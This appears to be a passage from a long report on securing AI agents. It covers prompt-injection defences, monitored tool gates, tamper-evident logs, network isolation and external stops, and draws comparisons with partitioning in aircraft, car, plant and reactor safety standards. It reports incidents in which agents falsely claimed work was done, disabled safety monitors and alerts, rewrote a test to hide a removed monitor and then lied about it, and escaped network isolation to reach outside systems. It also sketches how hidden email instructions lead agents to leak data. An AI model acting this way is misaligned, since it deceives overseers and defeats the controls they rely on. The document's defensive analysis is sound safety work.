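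Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if the following holds for any two possible values s₁ and s₂ of the user's private data:

If an attacker can use hidden instructions to tell s₁ from s₂, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart with the reference agent.

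Hidden instructions must not make the assistant reveal anything that the task wouldn't reveal anyway. An email containing the instruction "send your calendar" gains an attacker nothing, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the assistant also has access to a password reset code, an instruction to include the code creates a new leak, because the assistant would never send the code in reply to a genuine meeting request.

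When the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that a hidden instruction could call. Dongol proves that this ensures relative security for any plan, provided that each hidden instruction triggers a single call and the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the private data or the monitor's responses. If the plan itself withdraws the tools, it has to do so before the first untrusted text arrives. Otherwise, an agent could read an email, read a secret, and send the secret before losing its email tool.

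Withdrawing the email tool would protect the passenger's itinerary, but it would also stop the agent from sending the itinerary to the agency. The agent could instead keep the tool and send the email only with a user's approval. If the user approves just the next use of the tool, a hidden instruction can cause the agent to send a different message. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this. Even then, an attacker who can measure when messages arrive may learn whether a private value matches the approved text.

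Dongol proved or disproved relative security for 25 small example agents, using a program that checks every step of the proofs. The definition of relative security covers leaks but not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a booking. A monitor that blocks everything would also satisfy it. The definition applies only to agents with a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the airline agents in the τ²-bench experiments, which choose each call as the conversation develops.

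FIDES offers a different guarantee, called explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from flowing directly into places where an attacker can read it. An attacker may still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule that also prevented such inferences would block too many useful actions.

### Lost tasks and policy writing

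Palumbo and colleagues measured how much the downside depends on the policy. They applied two policies to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which also received a reminder of the user's request after each set of tool results.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

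The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. This test applied it to an ordinary agent, without the FIDES planner. FORGE's own policy checks whether the user requested the specific action and where its target came from, so the agent can often continue after reading an outside document. With FORGE's policy, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks as with the FIDES policy, for about the same protection, but still about a quarter fewer than with the reminder alone.

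*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to the defences. Many deployed agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas the undefended agents in benchmarks act without asking. If an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini had to ask each time, it would complete 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help. FIDES completed 50.1% without help, because its labels showed which actions needed no approval. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the policies in advance, completed 59.1%.

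Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once rather than ten tool calls. This saves time, but if the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the agent will trust that too. The experiment didn't test this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop any harmful action. They also point out that labels protect against attacks but not a model's own mistakes, so an airline may still want a person to approve large refunds.

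Someone also has to supply the information these systems rely on. FIDES needs a label for every source of data, CaMeL needs policies and a description of each tool's output, and Progent needs a person or a language model to decide what each task requires. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the strictest monitor allowed an average harm of 0.69 out of 10 with its full set of rules. When each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, the average rose to 1.62, and adding human review reduced it only to 0.80.

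## Which reports, approvals and records should the model not write?

People act on what an agent says as well as what it does. If the airline's agent writes that it has refunded a ticket, the passenger stops asking and staff close the case, even if no money has moved. A gate on the refund tool can't prevent this, because the agent can write the sentence without calling the tool.

The same problem arises when a coding agent fixes a bug and reports that "all tests pass". The model can make this claim after running every test, some of them or none. The test runner, an ordinary program that executes the tests, returns an exit code when it finishes. By convention, the code is 0 if every test passed and another number if not. If the harness starts the test runner and reads the exit code itself, the result is evidence, because it doesn't depend on anything the model writes afterwards.

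### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The developers worked on public projects and had agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

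Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the proposed change the user was waiting for had not been updated. Users needed a median of three further turns to resolve a disputed claim.

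Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' own reports with automatic scores on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. They recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The rate for all failures may differ, because this sample excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no status.

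The rate also varies between models. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots and must judge from images and sensor data whether they have completed a task. OpenAI's Astra correctly reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts. Two systems based on Anthropic's Opus models did so in 14 of 38 and 12 of 41 failed attempts.

Operators can concentrate on checking claims of success, because admissions of failure are more reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record. The record didn't support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. In a separate test, the agents they delivered gave accounts of their own work that contradicted the logs or results in 13 of 33 runs.

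### What code can establish about a result

Ordinary software can check many claims of this kind, though each check leaves something open.

| Agent's claim | Evidence that code can collect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Exit code from a test runner that the harness starts | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| "The program compiles" | The compiler's exit code | Whether the program does what the user wants |
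| "I proved the theorem" | Verdict of a proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| "I tested this version" | Matching hashes of the tested and delivered files | Whether the tests were adequate |
| "The contract says this" | An exact search of the contract | Whether the quotation misleads out of context |
| "I paid the refund" | An entry in the payment ledger | Whether the bank has credited the passenger |

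A file hash is a short value that code calculates from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash, so matching hashes show that two files are identical. In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Code could have detected the mismatch by comparing the delivered file's hash with the hashes of the tested versions.

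Yang and colleagues describe a similar mismatch on a live system. An agent uploaded a fix and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy." The health check had passed for an older version of the code, and the new version had not yet started. Git identifies each version by a hash, so a short script could have compared the hash of the version in the health check with the hash of the version that contained the fix.

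Passing a test shows only that something works under the conditions tested. In another session, an agent repaired a plugin and tested it in isolation with a simulated client. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should give the test conditions and list what remains unchecked, which in this case was startup in the real program.

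Evidence is also weaker if the agent chooses how to collect it. One agent ran a code-checking tool but filtered its output down to a line giving the number of files checked, 236. The agent then reported "All clean," although the tool can also print that line when it finds errors. Similarly, when a shell command pipes test results through a filter, the shell normally returns the filter's exit code, which can be 0 even if tests failed. The harness avoids these problems by running a command that the agent can't change.

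The agent shouldn't control the tests either. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent removed a safety monitor from a program and replaced the test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. A test runner would have correctly reported that the new test passed. To prevent this, the harness can run a copy of the tests from storage that the agent can't write to, and a person can review any proposed change to them.

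The airline can apply the same idea to what passengers read. After the model calls the refund tool, the harness looks up the refund in the payment ledger and fills in a standard confirmation with the amount, the card and the payment's status. If the ledger has no entry, the harness sends no confirmation. The model can still explain the decision, but the harness should send the confirmation as a separate message so that passengers don't mistake an incorrect sentence in the chat for a receipt.

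### What a person should see before approving

When a gate refers a call to a member of staff, they can judge only what appears on the screen. Suppose the agent describes a call as "Refund the passenger for the cancelled flight", but the call sends 640 to a card that wasn't used for the booking. The description omits the change of card, which is the important detail, though nothing it says is false. If hidden text in an email supplied the card number, the model may not have noticed anything unusual.

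The harness can build the display from the call instead:

1. It converts the arguments to a standard form and stores the call.
2. It looks up relevant facts, such as the price paid, earlier refunds and the card used for the booking.
3. It shows the call and these facts in a fixed layout, with a warning if the cards differ. The model's explanation can appear below, labelled as the agent's own text.
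4. If the person approves, the harness runs the stored call once. If the agent changes any argument, it needs a new approval.

Lambert's harness for a personal assistant follows the last step by running only the exact call that its owner approved. The layout must also treat the arguments as untrusted, because an attacker who controls a free-text field could fill it with words that look like part of the approval box, or with enough blank lines to push the amount off the screen.

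Even the exact text of a shell command such as `python fix.py` may not be enough for a person to know what it would change. The harness can first run the command in a disposable copy of the files, as the system in *Tether* does, and show the person which lines it would add or delete.

An accurate display helps only if people read it, and they read less carefully when requests are frequent. In the simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, even a reviewer who never tired usually approved something harmful eventually. The operator can reduce requests by letting the agent work freely where mistakes are harmless, such as in a sandbox without network access, and requiring approval only for actions that would have effects outside that environment.

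### Records that the agent can't edit

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine engineering work. On 3 October, one agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching Slack, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that the other agent had removed a program's monitoring while changing the program to match a reference version, and had then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

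OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, asking the agent was a poor way to find out what had happened. Comparing the program's code before and after the work would show that the monitor was missing, regardless of the agent's answer.

The Slack incident also shows that a complete log isn't enough if nobody sees it. According to Zorz, the monitor kept recording its findings, but the alerts no longer reached anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. An operator therefore has to keep the alert settings, as well as the log, out of the agent's reach.

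OpenAI also found several cases in which a monitored agent had launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has updated the automated reviewer it requires for its own programming agents so that the reviewer blocks attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case (an evidence-based argument that monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload, and to terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement. Enforcing the requirement in the system that runs the workloads would prevent an agent from bypassing it by changing a program's code.

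An airline can have the harness write its log, because the harness already handles every tool call. For each call, the harness records the time, the call itself, the gate's decision and the tool's actual response. It sends these entries to a separate machine that does not allow old entries to be changed or deleted, and on which the agent has no account.

The harness can also link the entries so that tampering becomes visible. Let rᵢ be the i-th entry and H a hash function. The harness stores a value hᵢ with each entry:

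hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the airline should keep a copy of the latest hash on another machine. The airline could also use that copy to check whether someone had deleted the most recent entries.

An unaltered log can still lack the information needed to settle a dispute. Yang and colleagues examined 395 challenged claims and left 56 unresolved because the records did not show the relevant state of the work. A list of commands, for example, may not show what a file contained at the time or which version a server was running. The harness can make later checks easier by recording file hashes and version numbers with each result.

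### Credentials and isolation

An agent can misuse any password or access token it can read, as PocketOS's coding agent did. A separate program called a proxy can hold the credentials instead. The agent sends its request without a token. The proxy checks the destination and operation, adds the token, forwards the request and returns only the response.

The agent can still send the proxy a harmful request, so the airline should give the proxy narrow permissions as well. A payment token that can issue refunds but can't change where future payments go would limit what a mistaken or manipulated agent could do.

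Withholding credentials also doesn't help when another organisation's system can be used without them. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
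- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic reported that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. An operator can prevent many such actions by limiting which addresses the agent can reach. This limit should apply to each network connection and not just to the text of the request, because a request to open a shortened link contains only the address of the shortening service. Checking each connection also covers the site that the link leads to.

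OpenAI tightened its network limits after a more serious incident in July, when one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model reached the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also used the service to exchange messages. The model then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

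In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger sandboxes for workloads that execute code written by models. It also described network controls designed to stop an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service from reaching the internet. By 23 October, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without internet access, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

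According to 日本時事新聞, three barriers now surround this training: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out. A single barrier would be a weak basis for confidence, since OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

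Isolation is harder to maintain once a model has to do useful work. OpenAI's employees use new models with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code, so at that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. The airline's agent needs to reach the booking and payment systems, but the airline can still block every other destination.

### Stopping an agent from outside

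Unlike the messages Summer Yue sent to her email agent, the stop that OpenAI's *Control Room* describes doesn't depend on the model. A central system tracks every research workload that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

日本時事新聞 reports that the infrastructure running the model carries out the halt, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The halt is delayed because the infrastructure briefly stores the result of its last check for permission to run, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models also stop producing output, so the system fails closed but interrupts research. Process plants go further by giving their shutdown systems separate processors and power.

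The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a configuration fault in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that, so a faster halt would have shortened the delay very little.

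A deadline can speed up the decision. In August OpenAI said that its highest-priority alerts should lead to a pause unless staff could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The deadline works only if the alert gets the right priority. Zorz reports that neither October incident received the highest rating and neither run stopped automatically.

Some actions finish too quickly for any such procedure to stop them. A 35-second halt would have come too late for PocketOS's database, even if someone had ordered it as the deletion began. *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, warns that monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem. Stopping the agent doesn't undo that action.

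The same documentation shows that monitoring doesn't always include an automatic stop. OpenAI can block a conversation from continuing only if it can recognise later requests as part of that conversation. For some other requests, it can send an alert but doesn't stop the agent. The monitoring doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

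A stop can also leave work half finished. If the airline's agent stops after cancelling a booking but before paying the refund, the passenger has neither a seat nor the money. OpenAI tells developers not to retry a stopped task automatically, and to have someone compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. At the airline, staff could check the harness's log, see that the booking was cancelled, and pay the missing refund themselves.

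## How does certified software separate a control from what it controls?

The two OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring in October 2026 could change the monitor's code or its alert settings. In an aircraft, a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor, that access would count as a design fault even if nothing had gone wrong. The safety standards in these fields are based on the assumption that the controlled software contains undiscovered mistakes, and they specify how to keep those mistakes from affecting the component that has to catch them.

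### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade for how rigorously engineers must develop a component, based on the harm its failure could cause. Each field has its own scale.

| Field | Main rules | Grades, strictest first |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | DO-178C | A, B, C, D, E |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | ASIL D, C, B, A, then QM |
| Process plants | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | SIL 4, 3, 2, 1 |
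| US nuclear reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules | Safety-related, or not |

In DO-178C, Level A is for software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Engineers set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. QM means ordinary quality management is enough. SIL stands for safety integrity level.

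The grade determines how much evidence the developer must produce. DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. The tests also become more demanding. Suppose the airline's gate allows a cancellation if the fare is refundable or staff have entered a waiver, and the passenger has not yet flown. At Level C the tests must execute every statement in the code, and one allowed cancellation and one refused cancellation could be enough for that. At Level A they must also show that each condition can change the verdict by itself, which takes four tests:

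1. The fare is refundable, there is no waiver, and the passenger hasn't flown. The gate allows the cancellation.
2. The fare is non-refundable and nothing else changes. The gate refuses.
3. Staff add a waiver to the second case. The gate allows it.
4. The passenger in the first case has flown. The gate refuses.

A gate that ignored waivers would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

### Why separation saves work

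The standards share a rule: without proven separation, less critical software must meet the level of the most critical software it could affect. Let L(d) be the level that component d needs because of the harm its own failure could do. The level that component c must meet is then

R(c) = max { L(d) : a fault in c could affect d },

where d can be c itself. Separation lowers R(c) by removing components from the set.

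Suppose the airline runs its refund gate in the same process as a logging library and a seat map. A bug in either could overwrite the gate's memory, so all three must meet the gate's level. If the airline moves the gate to its own machine, the seat map can return to a lower level. Likewise, if the agent can edit the gate's files, the model has to be as trustworthy as the gate, and the gate no longer keeps the model out of the trusted base.

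The rule can also discourage useful software, as Rushby (1999) pointed out in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An autopilot might benefit from continuous self-tests or information messages for the pilot. If those features share a computer with Level A code and nothing separates the two, the features must meet Level A too, so developers have a reason to leave them out.

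Separation is useful even between components at the same level. Developers find it much harder to show that software has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job. A function can also damage another function while still working normally. According to Rushby, the Phobos I spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

### Separate computers and shared computers in aircraft

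Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, its own computer. Rushby calls this a federated architecture. The functions exchange data but share very little else, so a fault in one is unlikely to spread to the others.

This protection is expensive. Critical functions need several copies of their hardware, and a large airliner of the period could have up to 50 processors across its major functions. One faulty processor could still prevent take-off, because a spare in another function couldn't replace it.

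Separation can also make control worse. The autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch, but a change in either affects both speed and flight path. With no higher function to coordinate them, each computer kept disturbing what the other was controlling. Engineers added operating modes to compensate, but the extra modes confused pilots.

Integrated modular avionics puts several functions on a shared computer system, so a faulty function could monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to its actuators. Partitioning is the set of hardware and software mechanisms that prevents this. By Rushby's benchmark, partitioning should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and dedicated communication lines.

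Rushby credits engineers at Collins with an alternative benchmark that is easier to test. Software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. A developer can then test a function on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and the results will still hold when another company installs its software there. An airline would likewise benefit from a gate it could test without running the model.

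Real functions exchange data, so the benchmark has to allow intended effects. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* summarises a position paper by aviation authorities that distinguishes two strengths of protection. Component X is strictly protected from Y if nothing Y does affects X's operation, and safely protected if nothing Y does affects X's safety properties. The airline's gate needs only safe protection, because the agent's calls have to affect what the gate does but must never make it approve a forbidden refund.

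### Partitioning in memory

Memory partitioning stops software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its devices. It usually relies on a memory management unit, a part of the processor that checks or translates every address a program uses:

1. A small program called the kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode and sets up a table of the memory that each partition may use.
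2. The partition's software runs in user mode, where it can't change the table.
3. When the software tries to read or write an address, the hardware consults the table and blocks anything outside the permitted area.
4. Before another partition runs, the kernel saves the processor's working values and loads those of the next partition, together with its part of the table.

Two partitions can exchange data through a buffer that one can write and the other can read. Rushby recommends a separate buffer for each pair of partitions. If partitions A and B shared one buffer for sending data to C, A could overwrite B's message. Because the hardware controls where data goes but doesn't check whether it is true, developers must also verify the receiving software on the assumption that the sender can put anything in the buffer at any time.

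Some devices, such as disk controllers, can bypass the memory management unit's check by writing directly to memory, so a faulty program could use one to overwrite another partition. One remedy is to wire the device's address lines so that it can reach only one area of memory. Where several partitions share a device, a partition dedicated to managing it can check each command. Rushby cites the Clementine spacecraft as an example of what can happen without such a check. A software fault sent garbage over its data bus, which an attached device interpreted as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

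Software can also do the memory check. In software fault isolation, a tool examines a program's machine code and adds a check before any memory access that it can't prove safe in advance. Rushby cites a reported overhead of 4% for these checks. Radiation could defeat them by flipping a bit in an address after it has been checked.

Rushby calculated that sharing a processor adds little to this risk. Let p be the probability that a bit flip strikes any one function, and q the probability that such a flip makes that function damage another. If a function shares the processor with n similar ones, flips elsewhere are n times as likely, but each has only about a q/n chance of damaging this particular function. Its total risk is therefore

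p + n × (pq/n) = p(1 + q),

which doesn't depend on n. A flip inside a large memory management unit could be worse, because one wrong entry in the table could send every access by a partition to the wrong place. The component that enforces separation needs protection from hardware faults as well.

### Partitioning in time

A partition that can't access another's memory can still stop it from working by using all the processor's time. A fixed schedule prevents this by limiting each partition's turn, for example to 20 milliseconds in every 100. The kernel sets a hardware timer before each partition runs and takes the processor back when the timer expires, whether or not the partition has finished.

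When the kernel takes the processor back from a partition, that partition may still hold a resource that others need, such as a shared file system. The kernel could seize the file system, but the interrupted work may have left the files inconsistent. Rushby therefore concluded that partitions should not share such resources directly. A managing partition should own the resource and ensure that one client's behaviour can't affect the service another receives.

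Unfinished work can interfere in less obvious ways. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics software, explains that a partition can start a transfer by another device just before the partition's time runs out. The transfer then competes with the next partition for memory. Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor, cause similar trouble because even noting one for later takes time from the running partition. Under a fixed schedule, Rushby recommends masking interrupts meant for other partitions, or having software check the device when its turn comes.

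A partition also can't wait for another to reply, since the other may be faulty and never do so. It has to leave its request in a buffer and keep running. An airline's software gate that requests missing information from the agent could be left waiting indefinitely in the same way, so it should refuse the call if no answer arrives within a fixed time.

A watchdog timer is a last defence against software that gets stuck. The software must reset the timer regularly, and if it stops, the timer interrupts or restarts it. This failed on the Magellan spacecraft when a design fault left a program in a loop that did nothing except reset the timer, so the timer did not trigger.

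### Guarding a shared data bus

Aircraft computers often communicate over a shared data bus, and a computer that transmits constantly can prevent all the others from transmitting. Some designs therefore put a guardian between each computer and the bus. In a time-triggered system, every computer transmits at fixed times. The guardian has its own clock and its own copy of the schedule, and it blocks its computer from transmitting outside the scheduled times.

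This works because the schedule determines in advance which transmissions are legitimate. If a computer transmits in response to events, the guardian can't verify those events unless it receives the same data and repeats the calculation. Rushby found that it can otherwise only limit the rate of transmissions. An agent's tool calls are also responses to events. A rate limit can stop an agent from issuing too many refunds, but to check a single refund, the gate has to look up the booking itself.

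A guardian can also depend too much on the computer it guards. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, one of the designs Rushby examined, the guardian took its synchronising signals from that computer to keep its own design simple. If the computer fell out of sync, so did the guardian, and the pair could transmit at the wrong moment. The effect didn't last long, because the pair also couldn't receive messages correctly, and the guardian cut off access after missing a set number of them.

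### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C replaced the edition in force when Rushby wrote. Its requirements for partitions are short:

- A partition must not contaminate another's code, data or input and output.
- It may use shared processor time only during its scheduled period.
- If hardware that only one partition uses fails, the failure must not harm the others.
- The software that provides the partitioning must have at least the highest level of any partition it separates.
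- The system's safety assessment must cover the hardware that provides the partitioning.

The standard also covers a monitor that guards a less assured function. Suppose an autopilot could cause a catastrophe by pushing the aircraft's nose down, but losing the autopilot would be a minor problem. If a monitor reliably detects the dangerous command and disconnects the autopilot, developers may assign the autopilot the level that corresponds to losing it. Three conditions apply. The monitor must have the level of the worst failure it guards against. Developers must show that it detects the intended faults under all necessary conditions. The failure that creates the hazard must not disable the monitor or the mechanism that disconnects the autopilot.

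This resembles pairing an agent with a gate. The gate supplies the rigour the agent lacks, but only for faults it can detect. A refund limit could detect every fault it is meant to catch, but a defamation monitor could not, because nobody can specify all the cases in advance.

### What ARINC 653 leaves open

ARINC 653 is often mentioned with partitioning because it defines a standard interface between avionics applications and the operating system. Applications written to this interface are easier to move between computers. But supporting the interface doesn't show that a particular operating system and processor keep their partitions apart. Rushby observed that standards of this kind concern the mechanics of system calls. Two products can offer identical calls even when only one has a fault in its memory tables.

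The evidence has to come from the product itself, and the product's design affects how hard it is to obtain. If the partitions run above a full operating system, their separation depends on a great deal of software. Rushby preferred a minimal kernel, with separate operating system services inside each partition. A fault in one partition's services then damages only that partition, and developers have to assure only the kernel and hardware to the highest level. Anderson similarly required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse.

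The related guidance on shared avionics computers, DO-297, requires that a hosted application have "no unintended effect on other hosted applications or functions," as quoted by Rapita Systems. Multicore processors make this harder. Rapita Systems points out that DO-178C, DO-297 and ARINC 653 were written for single-core processors, which run one partition at a time. With several cores, partitions can run simultaneously and slow each other down by competing for memory, even if each stays within its time slot. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, now have separate guidance for multicore processors, AC 20-193 and AMC 20-193.

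### Cars: interference and independence

ISO 26262 distinguishes between freedom from interference and independence. exida, a company that certifies safety products, explains both using the standard's 2011 definitions. In a cascading failure, one component fails and makes another fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event makes both fail. Two components have freedom from interference if no cascading failure between them violates a safety goal. To be independent, they must also have no common-cause failure that violates a safety goal.

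Suppose the airline's gate runs on a separate machine. If the agent crashes or fills its own disk, the gate keeps working, so the two have freedom from interference. But they aren't independent if both read the fare from the same database, because a faulty update that marks every ticket as refundable would cause the agent to propose improper refunds and the gate to approve them.

Freedom from interference allows some failures to spread, as long as none violates a safety goal. For software on one computer, ISO 26262 directs developers to consider three routes by which failures can spread: memory, timing, and the exchange of information. Messages may arrive late, out of order, twice or not at all, and the receiving software has to detect this.

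A less critical component that shares a system with a more critical one needs only freedom from interference to keep its lower ASIL. Engineers need independence to divide one demanding requirement between two components, which the standard calls decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements graded B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, as in B(D), because they must still integrate and test the combination to ASIL D.

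Take a power steering system whose motor must not turn the wheels against the driver's intention. Suppose this safety requirement has ASIL D. Engineers could decompose it as follows:

1. The controller commands only the torque that matches the driver's input. This requirement gets ASIL B(D).
2. A monitor on another chip compares the motor's torque with the driver's input, and disconnects the motor if they disagree. This requirement also gets ASIL B(D).
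3. Engineers check that either component could meet the original requirement if the other failed.
4. They carry out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for anything that could defeat both. Candidates include shared sensors, clocks, wiring, software libraries and power supplies.

Suppose both chips take their power from one voltage regulator. If the regulator stops, the motor gets no command and produces no torque. The driver loses assistance, which may violate another safety requirement, but the motor doesn't turn the wheels against the driver. The shared supply is more dangerous if its voltage drifts. The controller could then misread its sensor and command a torque that the driver never asked for, and the monitor could misread its own sensor in the same way and fail to detect the error.

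One event has made both components fail, so they aren't independent and the decomposition is void. Both must therefore meet ASIL D rather than the lower grade. The engineers could fit separate regulators. They could also add a circuit that disconnects the motor when the voltage leaves its permitted range, as long as that circuit doesn't take its reference voltage from the regulator it checks.

An agent with a gate most resembles the split into D and QM. The agent would need no special development, but the gate would have to meet the full requirement. Decomposition therefore wouldn't reduce the work of building the gate. It would only spare the developer from showing that the agent is safe. If the agent and the gate shared a source of wrong facts, that would invalidate the decomposition, just as the drifting voltage does.

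### Process plants: control and shutdown

A chemical plant has a basic process control system that keeps temperatures, pressures and levels where operators want them. A safety instrumented system shuts the process down if something goes wrong. It has sensors, a logic unit that determines when a shutdown is needed, and devices such as valves that carry it out. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants.

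IEC 61508 has the same rule about mixed levels. If one computer runs safety functions with different SILs, all the software must meet the highest SIL unless developers can show either that the functions are independent in both memory and time or that any violation of that independence is controlled.

IEC 61511 lets a plant's designers either develop the basic control system to the safety standard or keep it separate enough that it can't compromise the shutdown system. Most plants have good reason to keep it separate, since engineers adjust the control system often and every change to a safety system needs fresh evidence.

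Separation has to prevent a single fault from both creating a danger and hiding it from the safety system. In a storage tank, for example, the control system reads a level sensor and opens the inlet valve when the level is low, while the safety system should close a valve if the tank gets too full. If both use the same sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank and the safety system doesn't close its valve.

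The standard doesn't ban all sharing. It allows three main forms, each with a condition:

- The safety system can send its readings to the control system, provided that a fault in the connection can't affect the shutdown.
- The two systems can share hardware or software if engineers treat everything that could harm a safety function as part of the safety system, and develop it to the highest SIL it could affect.
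- They can share a device even if its failure would both upset the process and weaken the protection, but only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

The airline's payment database resembles the shared sensor. If the database fails to record a refund, the agent may try to pay it again, and a gate that reads the same database will not detect the earlier payment. A second record at the bank would allow the gate to detect it.

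### Nuclear reactors: no dependence on outside information

A reactor's protection system has several redundant safety divisions, each with its own equipment to detect and respond to trouble. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009), known as ISG-04, gives unusually specific guidance on how these divisions may communicate with each other and with non-safety equipment.

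A safety channel should not depend on any information or resource from outside its own division to work. The main exception is voting, in which the logic that decides whether to act compares results from several divisions. Outside signals must also be unable to block or delay the safety function, and the affected division must contain its own protection against them rather than rely on the sender to behave properly.

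ISG-04 goes on to describe how a message can enter a division without interfering with it:

1. A separate communications processor receives the message and deals with any errors in transmission.
2. It writes the data to a fixed place in a shared memory reserved for this exchange.
3. The processor that runs the safety function reads the memory when its own program reaches that point. It accepts no interrupts from outside and exchanges no acknowledgements.
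4. If both processors want the memory at once, the safety processor has priority. If it still can't get access, it completes its function on time without the data.

Messages must have a fixed format, and the safety logic must not use data from a message it doesn't recognise. No message may make the safety processor jump to a different set of instructions. A gate can follow the same rule by reading an amount and a booking code from fixed fields and ignoring any argument for an exception. A language model acting as the check can't follow this rule, because everything it reads can influence what it does next.

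Comparing sensors from different divisions can reveal a faulty one, but the code to do this makes the safety system more complex and gives one division a way to influence another. The NRC's ISG-04 therefore says to run these comparisons outside the safety system.

Nobody should be able to change a division's software while the division is operating. A physical switch or disconnected cable has to prevent such changes, because the NRC does not accept a disconnection that relies on software.

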